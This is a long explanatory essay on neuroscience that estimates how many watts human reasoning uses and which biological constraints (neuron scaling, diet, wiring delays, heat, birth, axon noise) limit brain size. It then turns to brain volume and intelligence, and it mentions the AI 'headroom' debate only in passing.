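The same set of frontal and parietal regions, called the multiple-demand network, becomes active when people work on very different kinds of hard problems, including puzzles and demanding tests of attention and memory. According to *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, reasoning about new problems activates patches on the outer side of the frontal lobe, in the folded tissue beneath it, on the inner surface between the two hemispheres, and along a groove in the parietal lobe. Neurons in corresponding areas of monkey brains change what they respond to depending on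 what the current step of a task requires.

Injuries are a better test than brain imaging of whether reasoning depends on a region, because a region could be active during reasoning without being necessary for it. If damage to a region makes people worse at reasoning, the region or something that passes through it was probably contributing.

Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues, in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, studied 80 people with long-standing, localised brain injuries. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and comes close to general reasoning as defined here. The study had two aims: to find out whether damage to the multiple-demand network lowers fluid intelligence, and to separate that network from language areas, which lie right beside it in the frontal lobe. They went about it as follows:

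1. They scanned 63 healthy people doing an easy and a hard version of a memory task, in which the volunteers had to remember four or eight locations in a grid. The regions that worked harder in the hard version gave a map of the multiple-demand network.
2. They scanned 220 healthy people reading sentences and lists of made-up words. The regions that responded more to sentences gave a map of the language system.
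3. Because both systems lie in slightly different places in different people, each map gave the proportion of volunteers who showed the effect at each point. The team multiplied each patient's injury by these proportions to measure the damage to each system.
4. They tested the patients on puzzles made of shapes and letters, and compared the results with an estimate of how each person would have scored before the injury. The estimate came from the person's age and performance on a reading test, using a formula derived from 33 healthy people.

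Greater damage to the multiple-demand network was associated with a greater loss of fluid intelligence (r = −0.30, p = 0.003), but damage to the language system was not (r = 0.04). Loss of verbal fluency, tested by asking people for as many words as possible beginning with a given letter, was associated with damage to the language system but not to the multiple-demand network. The overall size of the injuries could not easily explain both results.

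The result is good evidence that the network contributes to reasoning, but a correlation of 0.30 accounts for only about 9% of the variation in how much ability patients lost. Some of the rest is measurement error, since nobody had tested the patients' fluid intelligence before their injuries. Woolgar and colleagues accept that other regions may contribute. They excluded people with obvious aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, so the study provides less evidence about severe damage to the language system than its title implies.

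Other injury studies also find that frontal regions matter, but they differ on how much other regions contribute. *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (2010) examined 241 patients and linked g, the factor shared by different mental tests, to a limited set of frontal and parietal areas and the white matter that connects them. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* criticises earlier work on war veterans because several of the tests did not measure fluid intelligence and because head wounds also damage nerve fibres away from the wound. *Brain Area Necessary for Fluid Intelligence Identified*, from Neuroscience News, reports that a newer analysis of a large group of patients pointed mainly to the right frontal lobe, with only a weak contribution from the parietal lobe.

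All these studies show that reasoning depends on certain tissue, but they can't show how much of its activity is reasoning. In the same way, cutting power to an office would stop the accountants working but wouldn't reveal how much of the electricity they used.

### Reasoning outside the multiple-demand network

The cerebellum is the largest omission by number of neurons. A chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) argues that it does more than coordinate movement. Across mammals, the cerebellum has about four neurons for every neuron in the cortex, even though the cortex takes up a growing share of the brain's mass as brains get larger. If the cerebellum served only movement and the cortex grew mainly to serve thought, they would have no obvious reason to gain neurons together. In primates, the parts of the cerebellum that exchange signals with the prefrontal cortex have grown in step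 with it. *Delegation to automaticity* describes a large expansion of the links between the front of the cortex and the sides of the cerebellum.

The cerebellum and cerebral cortex grow together across species, but this is only indirect evidence that the cerebellum contributes to reasoning, since larger animals might need more of both for separate reasons. The injury study by Woolgar and colleagues could not test the idea, because all of its patients had damage in the cerebral lobes. Still, at least some of the cerebellum's 13% of brain energy should probably count towards reasoning.

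Structures beneath the cortex may also contribute to reasoning. One candidate is the striatum, which helps select actions. *Morphological and anatomical variations in subcortical anatomy between humans and chimpanzees* reports that the parts of the striatum that expanded most in humans are statistically associated with measures of language and fluid intelligence. White matter must also contribute, since frontal and parietal regions can't work together without fibres between them.

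Sensory and motor areas may also contribute to reasoning. Some cognitive scientists argue that thought reuses circuits that first evolved for perceiving and moving. For example, a person deciding whether a sofa will fit through a doorway may picture it turning, and a person counting silently may rehearse the words as if about to speak. If this argument is right, some activity in sensory and motor areas serves reasoning rather than sensing or moving.

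The injury evidence on this is mixed. The right frontal system that Neuroscience News describes includes the strips of cortex that handle movement and touch, which favours reuse. Their inclusion could also be a side effect of injuries rarely stopping at the border of a functional area, although the researchers designed their analysis to separate such patterns from real effects. However, Woolgar and colleagues cite their earlier finding that the size of an injury towards the back and underside of the brain, where much visual processing happens, didn't predict a loss of fluid intelligence. But their sample left out anyone who had lost part of the visual field, which probably excluded most people with serious damage to the primary visual cortex.

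### An estimate in watts

A rough estimate of the power that reasoning uses is

P = W × s × f

where W is the brain's total power, s is the share of it that a region uses, and f is the fraction of that region's activity that serves reasoning. The brain's power is about 15 W. The cortical grey matter uses about 51% of that, or 7.7 W.

The narrow case counts only the multiple-demand network. The network has no sharp edge, so its size depends on how many volunteers must show activity at a point before that point qualifies. The 24.1% of regions that Castrillon and colleagues found unusually expensive can serve as a stand-in, because most of them belong to frontal and parietal networks. The share of brain energy is then

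s = 0.51 × 0.241 ≈ 0.12.

The broad case counts all association cortex. Most of the 28.7% of regions with unusually low costs belong to sensory and motor networks, so the other 71.3% can stand in for the association cortex:

s = 0.51 × 0.713 ≈ 0.36.

Both proxies are crude. They are shares of the number of regions, and regions differ in size. The high-energy regions include some outside the multiple-demand network, and the broad case includes some sensorimotor regions because their energy use is ordinary. The broad figure in particular is therefore likely to be too high.

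Nobody has measured f, so the power has to be worked out for a range of values:

| Case | Share of brain energy | f = 1 | f = 0.5 | f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: multiple-demand network | 12% | 1.8 W | 0.9 W | 0.2 W |
| Broad: all association cortex | 36% | 5.5 W | 2.7 W | 0.5 W |

The value of f is hard to measure because the same neurons do several jobs. A region in the multiple-demand network may help with both solving a logic puzzle and finding a friend in a crowd. Nobody knows how much of the region's resting energy use supports reasoning. People could also reasonably disagree about whether remembering the rules of a puzzle is part of reasoning or something reasoning requires.

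Very low values are doubtful. A demanding task adds about 5% to the brain's energy use, or 0.75 W on a total of 15 W, and reasoning must use at least that much in total, though this minimum is only rough.

The other inputs change the result less. With Lennie's lower figure for the cortex and f = 1, the narrow case falls to 1.5 W and the broad case to 4.3 W. If the brain runs on 20 W, they rise to 2.5 W and 7.3 W. Counting the whole cerebellum would add 1.9 W. The most generous case assumes that everything except the sensorimotor stand-in serves reasoning, including the white matter and the brainstem, which gives 12.8 W.

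People debating AI sometimes say that higher thought uses about 10 W or less of the brain's power. The estimate above is consistent with this claim, but the claim is weak because 10 W is roughly what all the cortical grey matter in a 20 W brain uses, including the areas for seeing, hearing and moving. The true figure could be several times lower, but the available evidence isn't enough to determine how much lower.

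This uncertainty matters little to the headroom argument. If reasoning uses 1.8 W, giving it the brain's whole 15 W would increase the power available to it about eightfold. If it uses 5.5 W, the increase would be less than threefold. Only part of the brain reasons, but accounting for this adds a factor of perhaps three to eight to Legg's comparison with a data centre, which already contains a factor of ten million.

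### Does running the body take up much of the brain?

A related argument is that large parts of the brain exist to operate the body, so a mind without a body could use them for thought. Large animals usually have large brains. A cow's brain is several times the size of a macaque's, yet the macaque is far more inventive. The traditional explanation is that a bigger body needs more brain tissue because it has more skin to feel with and more muscle to control.

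The psychologist Harry Jerison turned this idea into a measure in 1973. The encephalization quotient, or EQ, is an animal's brain mass divided by the brain mass one would expect for its body:

EQ = E ÷ (k × M^b)

E is the brain's actual mass and M is the body's mass. The constants k and b come from a curve fitted to a group of species. An EQ of 1 means the brain has the mass expected for the body's size. Humans score between 7 and 8 when the curve is fitted to mammals in general. Jerison interpreted any brain mass above the expected amount as available for more complicated behaviour.

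With an EQ of 7.5, a human brain of 1,508 g has 7.5 times the roughly 200 g expected for a human's body size. If the EQ measures what its supporters say, humans are exceptional because running the body takes only that 200 g, which leaves about 1,300 g for other work. Removing the body would then increase the tissue available for thought by only about 15%.

However, Herculano-Houzel points out that the result depends on which species one uses to fit the curve. Compared with monkeys, apes and other close relatives, humans have an EQ of a little over 3, which would mean that about a third of the brain serves the body. In her own sample of primates, which did not include the great apes, the human brain came within 10% of the expected size, which would leave almost nothing for thought. The same brain can't devote 13%, 33% and 90% of its tissue to the body, so the expected mass probably doesn't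 measure body control at all.

The EQ also predicts ability badly. Capuchin monkeys have much higher EQs than gorillas, but gorillas do better in comparisons of cognitive performance. Among non-human primates, the best predictor is absolute brain size. A species can acquire a high EQ by evolving a smaller body, without any improvement in its brain. De Sousa and colleagues mention an extinct dwarf elephant from Sicily with an EQ of at least 5 and perhaps 7, close to the human value.

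Herculano-Houzel suggests that humans may have about the right brain for a primate of our size, and that the exceptions are gorillas and orangutans, with their unusually large bodies, rather than humans. She also doubts that body size determines brain size. The two could be correlated without one causing the other, especially since the brain does much of its growing before the body does. In rodents, larger brains also have larger neurons. Part of the extra mass in a big rodent's brain comes from these bigger cells, so it doesn't show that a bigger body needs proportionally more neurons to run it.

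Comparing whole animals gives a better idea of how much brain a body requires. Gorillas weigh as much as humans or more, but their brains are about a third the size of ours. Running a human-sized body can therefore take no more than a third of a human brain, and probably much less, because gorillas also use their brains to think. The capybara, a South American rodent, often weighs around 50 kg, as much as a small adult human. Its brain weighs 75 g, 5% as much as a human brain, and has about 1.6 billion neurons, 2% as many. That is enough for it to breathe, swim, find food and escape predators. It lacks human hands, speech and eyesight, which all need a great deal of additional cortex, but people use them for much more than keeping the body going.

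A mind without a body would gain the most from freeing the energy used by the sensorimotor cortex. Based on the stand-in used above, this region uses about 15% of the brain's energy, or 2.2 W. Transferring all of that to reasoning would raise the broad estimate from 5.5 W to 7.7 W and the narrow one from 1.8 W to 4 W.

Those are upper limits, because they assume that reasoning does not already use the transferred tissue. If people solve spatial problems partly with circuits for seeing and moving, converting those circuits to other work would remove an ability as well as free some power. The loss would probably be small for a mind that only proved theorems in symbolic logic, but considerable for one that designed engines. A builder of machines could avoid this tradeoff by keeping whatever serves spatial reasoning and leaving out the brainstem's control of breathing and heartbeat. In a human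 brain, that would save very little, since the brainstem is only part of the remaining 8% of the brain's mass.

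## What stops animal brains from growing larger or faster

Using the brain's sensory and motor tissue for reasoning instead would increase the power available for reasoning by a small factor at most. An animal that reasoned far better than humans would probably need a larger brain, faster signals or better neurons. But an African elephant's brain weighs three times as much as ours and an orca's four times as much, and neither animal reasons as well as we do.

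### Neuron counts across species

Most of the figures below come from *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025). The counts were made by breaking tissue down into loose nuclei. The predictions come from a formula based on brain mass in whales' closest living relatives, even-toed hoofed mammals such as cattle and giraffes.

| Species | Brain mass | All neurons | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
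|---|---|---|---|
| Human | about 1,500 g | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | 20–40 billion (range for great apes) | 6–7 billion |
| African elephant | 4,420 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Short-finned pilot whale | 2,818 g | no count | 3.0 billion (predicted) |
| Orca | 6,052 g | no count | 4.7 billion (predicted) |

Humans rank first in this table only for the number of cortical neurons. In Douglas Fox's *Scientific American* article *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011), the neurobiologist Gerhard Roth says that the only thing that correlates tightly with intelligence across species is the number of cortical neurons together with the speed of their signals. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons from three studies of the human cortex. Even the lowest is above the 8 to 9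 billion estimated for gorillas and orangutans.

### Why primates fit more neurons into a brain

In most mammals, neurons get bigger as brains get bigger, so a large brain holds fewer neurons than its weight suggests. In primates, most neurons stay small. The difference shows up in a scaling rule of the form

M = k × N^b

where M is the mass of the cortex, N is its number of neurons and k is a constant. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues give b as about 1.58 for non-primates and 1.09 for primates. Ten times as many cortical neurons therefore require a cortex 38 times as heavy in a non-primate, but only 12 times as heavy in a primate.

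Neuron density in the brain as a whole follows the same pattern. When brain mass doubles, density falls by about 22% in rodents and about 8% in primates, calculated from the exponents Herculano-Houzel reports. A rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh 45 kg, according to Scientific American.

Many kinds of small mammals have densely packed neurons, and primates mostly kept that density as their brains grew. Humans therefore have two advantages over other mammals: they are primates, and they have the largest brains of any living primate.

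### The dispute over the pilot whale

The long-finned pilot whale may have far more cortical neurons than humans do. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* estimated an average of 37.2 billion in ten whales, ranging from 29.1 to 46.3 billion. That is almost twice the human estimate from the same method, stereology, in which researchers cut the brain into thin slices, count the cells in small sample areas and use those counts to estimate the total.

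*Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* extrapolated from hoofed mammals to whales and predicted only about 3 billion cortical neurons for the pilot whale. The minke whale was the first good test of such predictions. In 2007, Eriksen and Pakkenberg had used stereology to estimate 12.8 billion cortical neurons in this species. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues dissolved half of one minke whale's brain, doubled the neuron count, and got 3.2 billion, close to the 3.4 billion that the rule for non-primates predicts.

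They attribute the earlier figure to sparse sampling. Eriksen and Pakkenberg examined 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, probably an average of less than one per window. The two studies roughly agree on the number of supporting cells, so the new method is unlikely to have lost cells in general.

Sparse sampling doesn't fully explain why the two estimates differ by a factor of four. It makes an estimate less precise but doesn't normally bias it in one direction, and the random error from counting only 215 neurons is about 7%. Uneven density across the cortex would add to the error, but it is not obvious why it would make every whale estimate too high. Older direct counts in the fin whale gave 6,500 to 7,000 neurons per milligram of grey matter. At that density, the minke whale's cortex would have 7 to 8 billion neurons, which is between the two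 estimates.

The low figure for pilot whales is also only a prediction. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes the same rule covers the minke, a filter-feeding whale, and the pilot whale, a toothed one. Such rules can be wrong for individual species. Raccoons have twice as many cortical neurons as expected, and brown bears have about a quarter of the expected number. The primate formula predicts 24.5 billion for humans, about 50% more than the actual count. Errors of this size are too small to explain the gap between 3 billion and 37 billion, so the low figure is more likely to be near the truth, but nobody has checked by applying both methods to the same pilot whale.

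Humans have more cortical neurons than pilot whales if the whales have 3 billion, which fits the human lead in reasoning. But if the whales have 37 billion, the number of neurons can't explain that lead by itself. It may not be enough even at the lower count, because neurons differ between species. Neurons in the minke whale's cortex have shorter, less branched input fibres than those in a giraffe's. They also contain a protein associated with producing heat, so some of their energy may go on keeping the brain warm. The same number of neurons could therefore process less information in a whale than in a monkey.

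### Food

Herculano-Houzel estimates that the human brain's 86 billion neurons use 516 kcal a day, or 6 kcal per billion neurons. The better supported figure of 15 W for the whole brain gives 3.6 kcal a day per billion. Energy use per neuron varies little between the species she compared, so a primate that adds neurons has to find extra food almost in proportion to the number added.

Time then becomes the limit. Great apes have 20 to 40 billion neurons, spend about 9% of their calories on them and forage for up to eight hours a day, according to Scientific American. A rough calculation shows how much a human brain would add:

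1. An ape with 30 billion neurons needs 180 kcal a day for its brain, at 6 kcal per billion.
2. If that is 9% of its total, it eats 2,000 kcal a day, or 250 kcal for each of its eight hours.
3. Another 56 billion neurons would need 336 kcal a day.
4. At 250 kcal an hour, that takes an extra 1.3 hours, for a total of 9.3 hours a day.

Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel made a more detailed calculation in 2012 and also concluded that a human living on raw food, gathered as apes gather it, would need to feed for more than nine hours a day. Herculano-Houzel thinks our ancestors escaped this limit by cooking, which makes plants easier to digest and releases fat from carcasses.

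Food processing in general is a safer explanation for the growth of human brains than cooking alone. *A model for brain life history evolution* finds that food processing could have allowed the brain to expand substantially without social competition, but the model counts cutting and pounding with stone tools as processing, as well as cooking. Evidence of controlled fire dates from 1.5 million to 130,000 years ago and is more certain for the later part of that period, when human brains had already grown a great deal.

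Energy for a larger human brain may also have come from a smaller gut, as Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed in 1995 in their expensive-tissue hypothesis. Guts use a lot of energy, and humans have small ones for their size. A better diet may have allowed the gut to shrink, leaving more energy for the brain. Later tests gave mixed results. Ana Navarrete and colleagues compared 100 mammal species in 2011 and found no general tendency for larger-brained mammals to have smaller guts. But when Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for larger brains, the fish developed smaller guts. A trade-off between brain and gut is evidently possible, but mammals have usually met the energy needs of larger brains in other ways.

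Even so, food does not firmly limit the size of human brains today. A brain with twice as many neurons would need an extra 310 to 516 kcal a day, about as much as one meal. People living on a hunter-gatherer diet have also had somewhat larger brains than ours. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives an average braincase of 1,499 ml for 29 *Homo sapiens* skulls from the Upper Palaeolithic, which ended about 12,000 years ago, and reports that the average has fallen since.

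### Wiring and delay

A brain with more neurons needs more connections. If every unit in a network is linked to every other, U units need U(U − 1) one-way links, so ten units need 90 and a hundred need 9,900. Brains avoid this growth by linking each neuron to a smaller fraction of the others as the number of neurons rises. Hofman estimates that each small module of the human cortex connects to about a thousand others, so a signal can get from one module to another in about two steps on average.

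Wiring still takes up a larger share of the brain in primates with larger brains. White matter makes up 9% of the brain of a pygmy marmoset, a tiny monkey, and about 35% of a human brain. Hofman's trend implies that white matter would fill about half of a primate brain of 3,000 cm³.

Signals also have farther to travel in a larger brain. A brain with twice the volume is 26% wider, so signals have to move 26% faster to cross it in the same time. Thicker axons could make up the lost time, but in an axon without insulation, speed rises only with the square root of the diameter, so the axon has to be 59% thicker. It also has to be 26% longer, so it takes up 3.2 times as much space in a brain with only twice as much room.

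Axons wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulation, do better because their signal speed rises roughly in proportion to their diameter. In a brain of twice the size, each long axon would need only twice the space to carry signals across in the same time. But the brain would then have room for only as many long axons as before, with no space for those of its additional neurons. Thicker axons also use more energy. Balasubramanian told Scientific American that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes its signals only about 40% faster.

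Larger brains have somewhat thicker axons, though not thick enough to cancel the extra delay, and their neurons are somewhat less well connected. More of the work happens locally, in specialised areas. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi argues that the many distinct areas of large brains, long regarded as a sign of intelligence, are partly a way of coping with poor connections. If he is right, a larger brain such as a cow's needs more areas than a mouse's just to function.

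Synapses delay signals regardless of how far the signals travel. A signal takes about 2 milliseconds to cross a chemical synapse, according to Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick's *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain*. A chain of reasoning that passed through 100 of these synapses in sequence would therefore spend a fifth of a second crossing them, however fast the axons were. Electrical synapses, where current passes directly between cells, are much faster, but Cochrane and colleagues attribute learning to chemical synapses.

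### Heat and birth

All the power a brain uses ends up as heat, and blood carries most of that heat away. If the heat escaped through the skull instead, it would seriously limit brain size, because a brain doubled in every dimension would produce eight times as much heat but have only four times the surface through which to lose it.

Cochrane and colleagues calculated how large a blood-cooled brain could get. They assumed that the human brain gives off 50 W of heat, more than three times the best estimate, so they probably overstated the problem. Even so, they concluded that heat alone was unlikely to limit a human-type brain until it was at least ten times its present diameter.

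Space for blood vessels runs out sooner, though no animal has come near this limit. Vessels take up about 7% of the human brain, and in one model this share doubles each time the brain's diameter doubles, to 14%, 28% and then 57%. After the third doubling, the brain would still contain well over 200 times as much working tissue as it does now.

Birth looks like a tighter constraint. Walking upright favours a narrow pelvis, and a baby's head has to pass through it. Humans get around this because most of their brain growth happens after birth. A newborn's brain weighs roughly 350 to 400 g, less than a third of its adult weight. An adult brain of 2,800 g could be the same size at birth if it grew by 2,400 g afterwards instead of 1,000 g.

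The extra burden would then fall on childhood. The brain already uses half or more of an infant's resting energy, and a larger one would probably mean a longer period of dependence and fewer children. Hofman concludes that pelvic anatomy does not set the limit on adult brain size. This seems right, because the pelvis restricts brain size only at birth, and caesarean sections have loosened even that restriction.

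### Noise in thin axons

Smaller neurons would ease several of these problems, since they would pack more closely and need shorter connections, but random noise limits how far they can shrink.

The protein channels that let sodium into an axon during a spike are so small that the random motion of molecules can open them. A thick axon has thousands of channels acting together, so one accidental opening changes the voltage very little. A thin axon has fewer channels, and each opening has a larger effect. Below a certain diameter, a single accidental opening can set off a spike without any input.

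Faisal, White and Laughlin calculated in 2005 that this makes signalling impossible in axons thinner than about 0.1 micrometres and in cell bodies smaller than about 3 micrometres (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre). Faisal and Laughlin restated the result in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* (2007), then simulated individual channels to find out what happens to spikes in axons just above the limit.

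In an axon 0.2 micrometres wide, an accidental spike appeared about once a second. Spikes hardly ever failed, but their timing became less exact as they travelled. Over 2 mm, the typical timing error grew from 0.38 to about 0.6 milliseconds, and the information carried by each spike fell from 3.5 to 2.6 bits. Axons thicker than 0.5 micrometres were reliable. Changing the properties of the channels and the membrane by 50% in either direction did not remove these effects.

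Real axons come close to the limit. Faisal and Laughlin give average diameters of 0.2 micrometres for the parallel fibres of the cerebellum and 0.3 micrometres for the local branches that connect neurons within the cortex. Laughlin told Scientific American that axons become impossibly noisy at 0.15 to 0.2 micrometres, a higher threshold than in his papers. He said those in cortical grey matter are "pretty close to the physical limit".

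An average cortical branch could shrink to a third of its diameter before reaching the 0.1-micrometre limit, and would then take up a ninth of the space per unit of length. But signal speed varies with the square root of diameter, so its signals would travel at only 58% of their former speed, and they would be much noisier. Shrinking cell bodies would cause further problems. *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* models compartments of different sizes and finds that those under 5 micrometres fire spontaneously more than ten times a second. They also appear to have too little room for the mitochondria needed to power their spikes.

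Stiffer channels would open at random less often, but the cell would need more energy to open them when needed. The minimum size is therefore partly a compromise between reducing noise and saving energy.

### Attempts to calculate a maximum

Hofman's often-quoted peak of about 3,500 cm³ comes from extending the trends in monkeys, apes and humans to larger brains. Grey matter grows almost in proportion to the brain, with an exponent of 0.985, and white matter grows faster, with an exponent of 1.241. Whatever the cortex and its wiring don't fill is left for the subcortical parts, including the cerebellum and brainstem:

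S = V − a × V^0.985 − b × V^1.241

In a model fitted to living species, subcortical volume at first grows with the brain. It reaches a maximum of 366 cm³ when the brain is 3,575 cm³, then shrinks as white matter crowds it out. At about 8,750 cm³, the brain would be entirely cortex and white matter. Human brains have about two-thirds of the maximum subcortical volume.

Hofman infers that processing power peaks where subcortical volume does, because a brain with a shrinking core would be worse at combining information. That is plausible, but the cortex would still be growing at that point. The calculation doesn't include processing power, so it doesn't show how much a larger cortex would add to it or a smaller core would take away.

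The peak also depends heavily on how fast white matter grows. Hofman gives an exponent of 1.28 for folded mammalian brains in general, which lowers the peak to roughly 2,800 cm³ with the same human starting point. An exponent of 1.20 raises it above 5,000 cm³. Small changes in the exponent have large effects because the calculation extends a trend to brains more than twice the size of any in the data.

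Hofman's result is specific to one brain design. He says that his model assumes a constant design, and elephants don't fit it. Their brains are larger than the size at which his model peaks, and the cerebellum makes up about a quarter of the mass. At 1.1 kg, it is three times the maximum that the model allows for all subcortical parts combined.

Cochrane and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They defined intelligence as the number of stored memories a brain can compare with its current situation in a given time. They left out how cleverly the brain chooses among its responses, and assumed that every incoming signal must be able to reach every synapse. What matters in their model is therefore how long a signal takes to cross the brain. They reasoned as follows:

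1. If axons take up four times the volume, signals travel twice as fast.
2. A brain with four times the volume is 1.59 times as wide.
3. Signals therefore cross it 2 ÷ 1.59 ≈ 1.26 times as fast, a gain of about 25%.
4. A larger brain needs a larger share of its space for blood vessels, which cuts the gain to 15%. At eight times the volume, performance falls by 12%.

The 25% gain depends on step 1, which holds for myelinated axons. For axons without myelin, the square-root rule that Cochrane and colleagues give earlier in the same paper implies that signals would travel only 1.41 times as fast. Signals would then take longer to cross the larger brain than they take to cross the present one, turning the 25% gain into an 11% loss.

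This argument also assumes that all the extra volume goes to thicker axons and none to more neurons, so it was unlikely to show a large benefit from size. According to Hofman's summary, an analysis that varied connectivity and signal speed together placed the human brain 20 to 30% below the best possible performance, which would require a brain of about twice the present volume.

Both calculations therefore put the best brain size at two to three times ours, but their agreement is weaker support than it seems. They measure different things, neither of which is reasoning, and both assume today's neurons and general brain plan. The modest correlation between brain size and test scores among living people doesn't show how well a much larger brain would reason, because it covers only a narrow range of sizes. Laughlin doubts that there is a hard maximum like the speed of light. He expects each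 addition to the brain to be less worthwhile than the last, which fits the evidence better than a precise peak does.

### Birds have cheaper neurons

All these estimates are based on mammalian neurons, but birds have neurons of other kinds. A macaw's brain weighs about 20 g, and a minke whale's weighs more than a hundred times as much. Yet according to Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, macaws have about as many neurons in the pallium (the part of a bird's brain that corresponds to the cerebral cortex) as minke whales, macaques and baboons do.

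Bird neurons also use less energy. Kaya von Eugen and colleagues measured glucose use in pigeons in 2022 and found that each neuron consumed about a third as much as the average mammalian neuron. If human neurons ran at that rate, the brain's 86 billion neurons would use about 5 W instead of 15 W, or 15 W could support about 250 billion neurons.

It is doubtful that a bird-style brain that large would work as well as those numbers suggest. No living bird has a brain anywhere near 100 g, so nobody knows whether the wiring problems of a brain weighing more than a kilogram would allow such dense packing. Smaller neurons may also each have fewer synapses and do less work. But parrots and crows solve problems that challenge monkeys, so their neurons can't be much less capable than ours per unit of volume.

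Energy use per synapse also varies among mammals. *Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains* finds that a synapse in a monkey or human cortex may use only a fifth or a sixth as much glucose as one in a rat or cat. So although Herculano-Houzel found that energy use per neuron is nearly constant, the number of synapses each neuron supports with that energy differs widely.

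These comparisons weaken one of Roth's arguments that brain design is mature. He points out that honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals have strikingly similar circuits for smell, vision and navigation, although their brains look very different. When separate lineages arrive at the same solution, there is often little left to improve. That may be true of the circuit plan, but the neurons in bird and mammal circuits differ greatly in size and energy use, so evolution has not brought all brains to the same optimum.

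### How firm is the biological limit?

Physics imposes some of these constraints on any thinking system. Signals take time to travel, computation produces heat, and random motion disrupts small components more. The specific limits on brains arise because neurons use ion channels and chemical messengers. Their signals therefore travel at 1 to 10 metres per second, synapses add delays of 2 milliseconds, and axons must be at least 0.1 micrometres wide. A system built from other components would have different speeds, delays and minimum sizes.

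Animal brains can't escape the physical limits of their cells, because evolution modifies existing cells and can't start again with new materials. Evolution can change how densely the cells pack, how much energy they use and how they connect, as it has done in different ways in primates and birds. The limits set by birth and diet are even easier to change. They may explain why human brains stopped growing when they did, but they don't show that a larger human brain couldn't function.

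Hofman's claim that humans are close to the biological limit is therefore stronger than his evidence. Brains of our type probably gain less and less from extra size, and a reasonable guess is that the gains end at two or three times the present volume. Nobody has calculated a maximum for brains made of neurons in general, including neurons like those of birds, which are smaller and use less energy.

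## What differences between people say about the limit

Two people whose brains weigh the same and use the same 15 W can differ greatly in what they can work out. One may prove new theorems while the other can't follow the proofs, so size and energy alone don't determine how well a brain reasons. People who think humans are far from any maximum often use this argument. Their usual example is John von Neumann (1903–1957), a Hungarian-American mathematician who also did important work in physics, computer design and game theory.

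*On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (Hsu, 2014) quotes several people who knew John von Neumann. The physicist Enrico Fermi told a former student that von Neumann thought faster than Fermi by as much as Fermi thought faster than the student. Herman Goldstine, a computer pioneer, asked von Neumann how *A Tale of Two Cities* begins. Von Neumann recited the first chapter from memory until Goldstine stopped him ten or fifteen minutes later.

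A reader of Jacob Cannell's essay on brain efficiency took von Neumann as proof that a brain can be orders of magnitude more productive without using much more energy. Cannell replied that von Neumann was one of several people whose brains had learned unusually efficient ways of handling numbers, which evolution never selected for. He claims high efficiency only for tasks that mattered to our ancestors, such as vision. He accepts that brains are probably inefficient at recent tasks such as multiplying large numbers, so a gift for calculation is consistent with his view.

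That answers the point about arithmetic, but von Neumann also produced new mathematics. Cannell's analysis leaves out the methods people learn for discovering things such as theories of physics, so it can't rule out large improvements in those methods. He is right, though, that one exceptional person doesn't demonstrate a difference of orders of magnitude, because nobody has a scale of reasoning on which one person scores ten times as high as another.

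Scales of achievement can exaggerate differences in thinking ability. According to Nautilus' *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, the physicist Lev Landau ranked theorists in classes, each with ten times the impact of the class below. He eventually gave himself a 2 and Einstein a 0.5, which implies that Einstein had about 30 times his impact. But whoever solves a problem first gets most of the credit, so a small advantage in thinking can produce a large one in impact. In a long-running American study of children who scored in the top 1% on tests before age 13, the highest-scoring group was 18 times as likely as the lowest to earn a doctorate in science or engineering, which does not mean that they reasoned 18 times as well.

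### Brain volume and test scores

Researchers began collecting the brains of dead scientists and artists in the 1830s. According to *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence*, dissecting these brains revealed little about exceptional ability. Einstein's brain weighed 1,230 g, below the average for men. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) later let researchers measure brain volume in large numbers of living people and compare it with intelligence test scores.

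The first such study found a correlation of 0.51 in 40 college students. Larger studies found much weaker correlations. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 194 independent samples, totaling more than 26,000 people, and found a correlation of 0.24 in healthy people. It also repeated the analysis with many choices about which studies to include and how to combine them. Most reasonable choices gave results in the mid-0.20s, and the most extreme gave 0.10 and 0.37.

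Even 0.24 may be slightly too high, because researchers are more likely to publish strong correlations than weak ones. Nave, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, avoided this problem by registering their analysis plan in advance. They studied 13,608 adults from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and found a correlation of 0.19 after controlling for sex, age, height, socioeconomic status and ancestry.

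Their test was crude, with 13 questions and a two-minute limit. When the same people took it more than once, their scores correlated at only 0.60 to 0.69. An unreliable test makes any correlation look weaker than it is, and the usual correction is to divide by the square root of the test's reliability:

0.19 ÷ √0.65 ≈ 0.24.

This probably corrects too much, since Nave and colleagues averaged the scores of people who took the test several times. Still, it shows the two results agree better than they seem to. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* used four tests instead of one to estimate g, the factor that different mental tests share. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* gives the resulting correlation as 0.276.

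Squaring the correlation between brain volume and IQ gives the share of the variation in IQ scores that volume accounts for. Multiplying the correlation by 15, the standard deviation of IQ, gives the predicted difference in IQ points for each extra standard deviation of volume.

| Study | People | Correlation | Variation explained | IQ points per extra standard deviation of volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
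| Pietschnig and colleagues, healthy samples | 23,403 | 0.24 | 5.8% | 3.6 |
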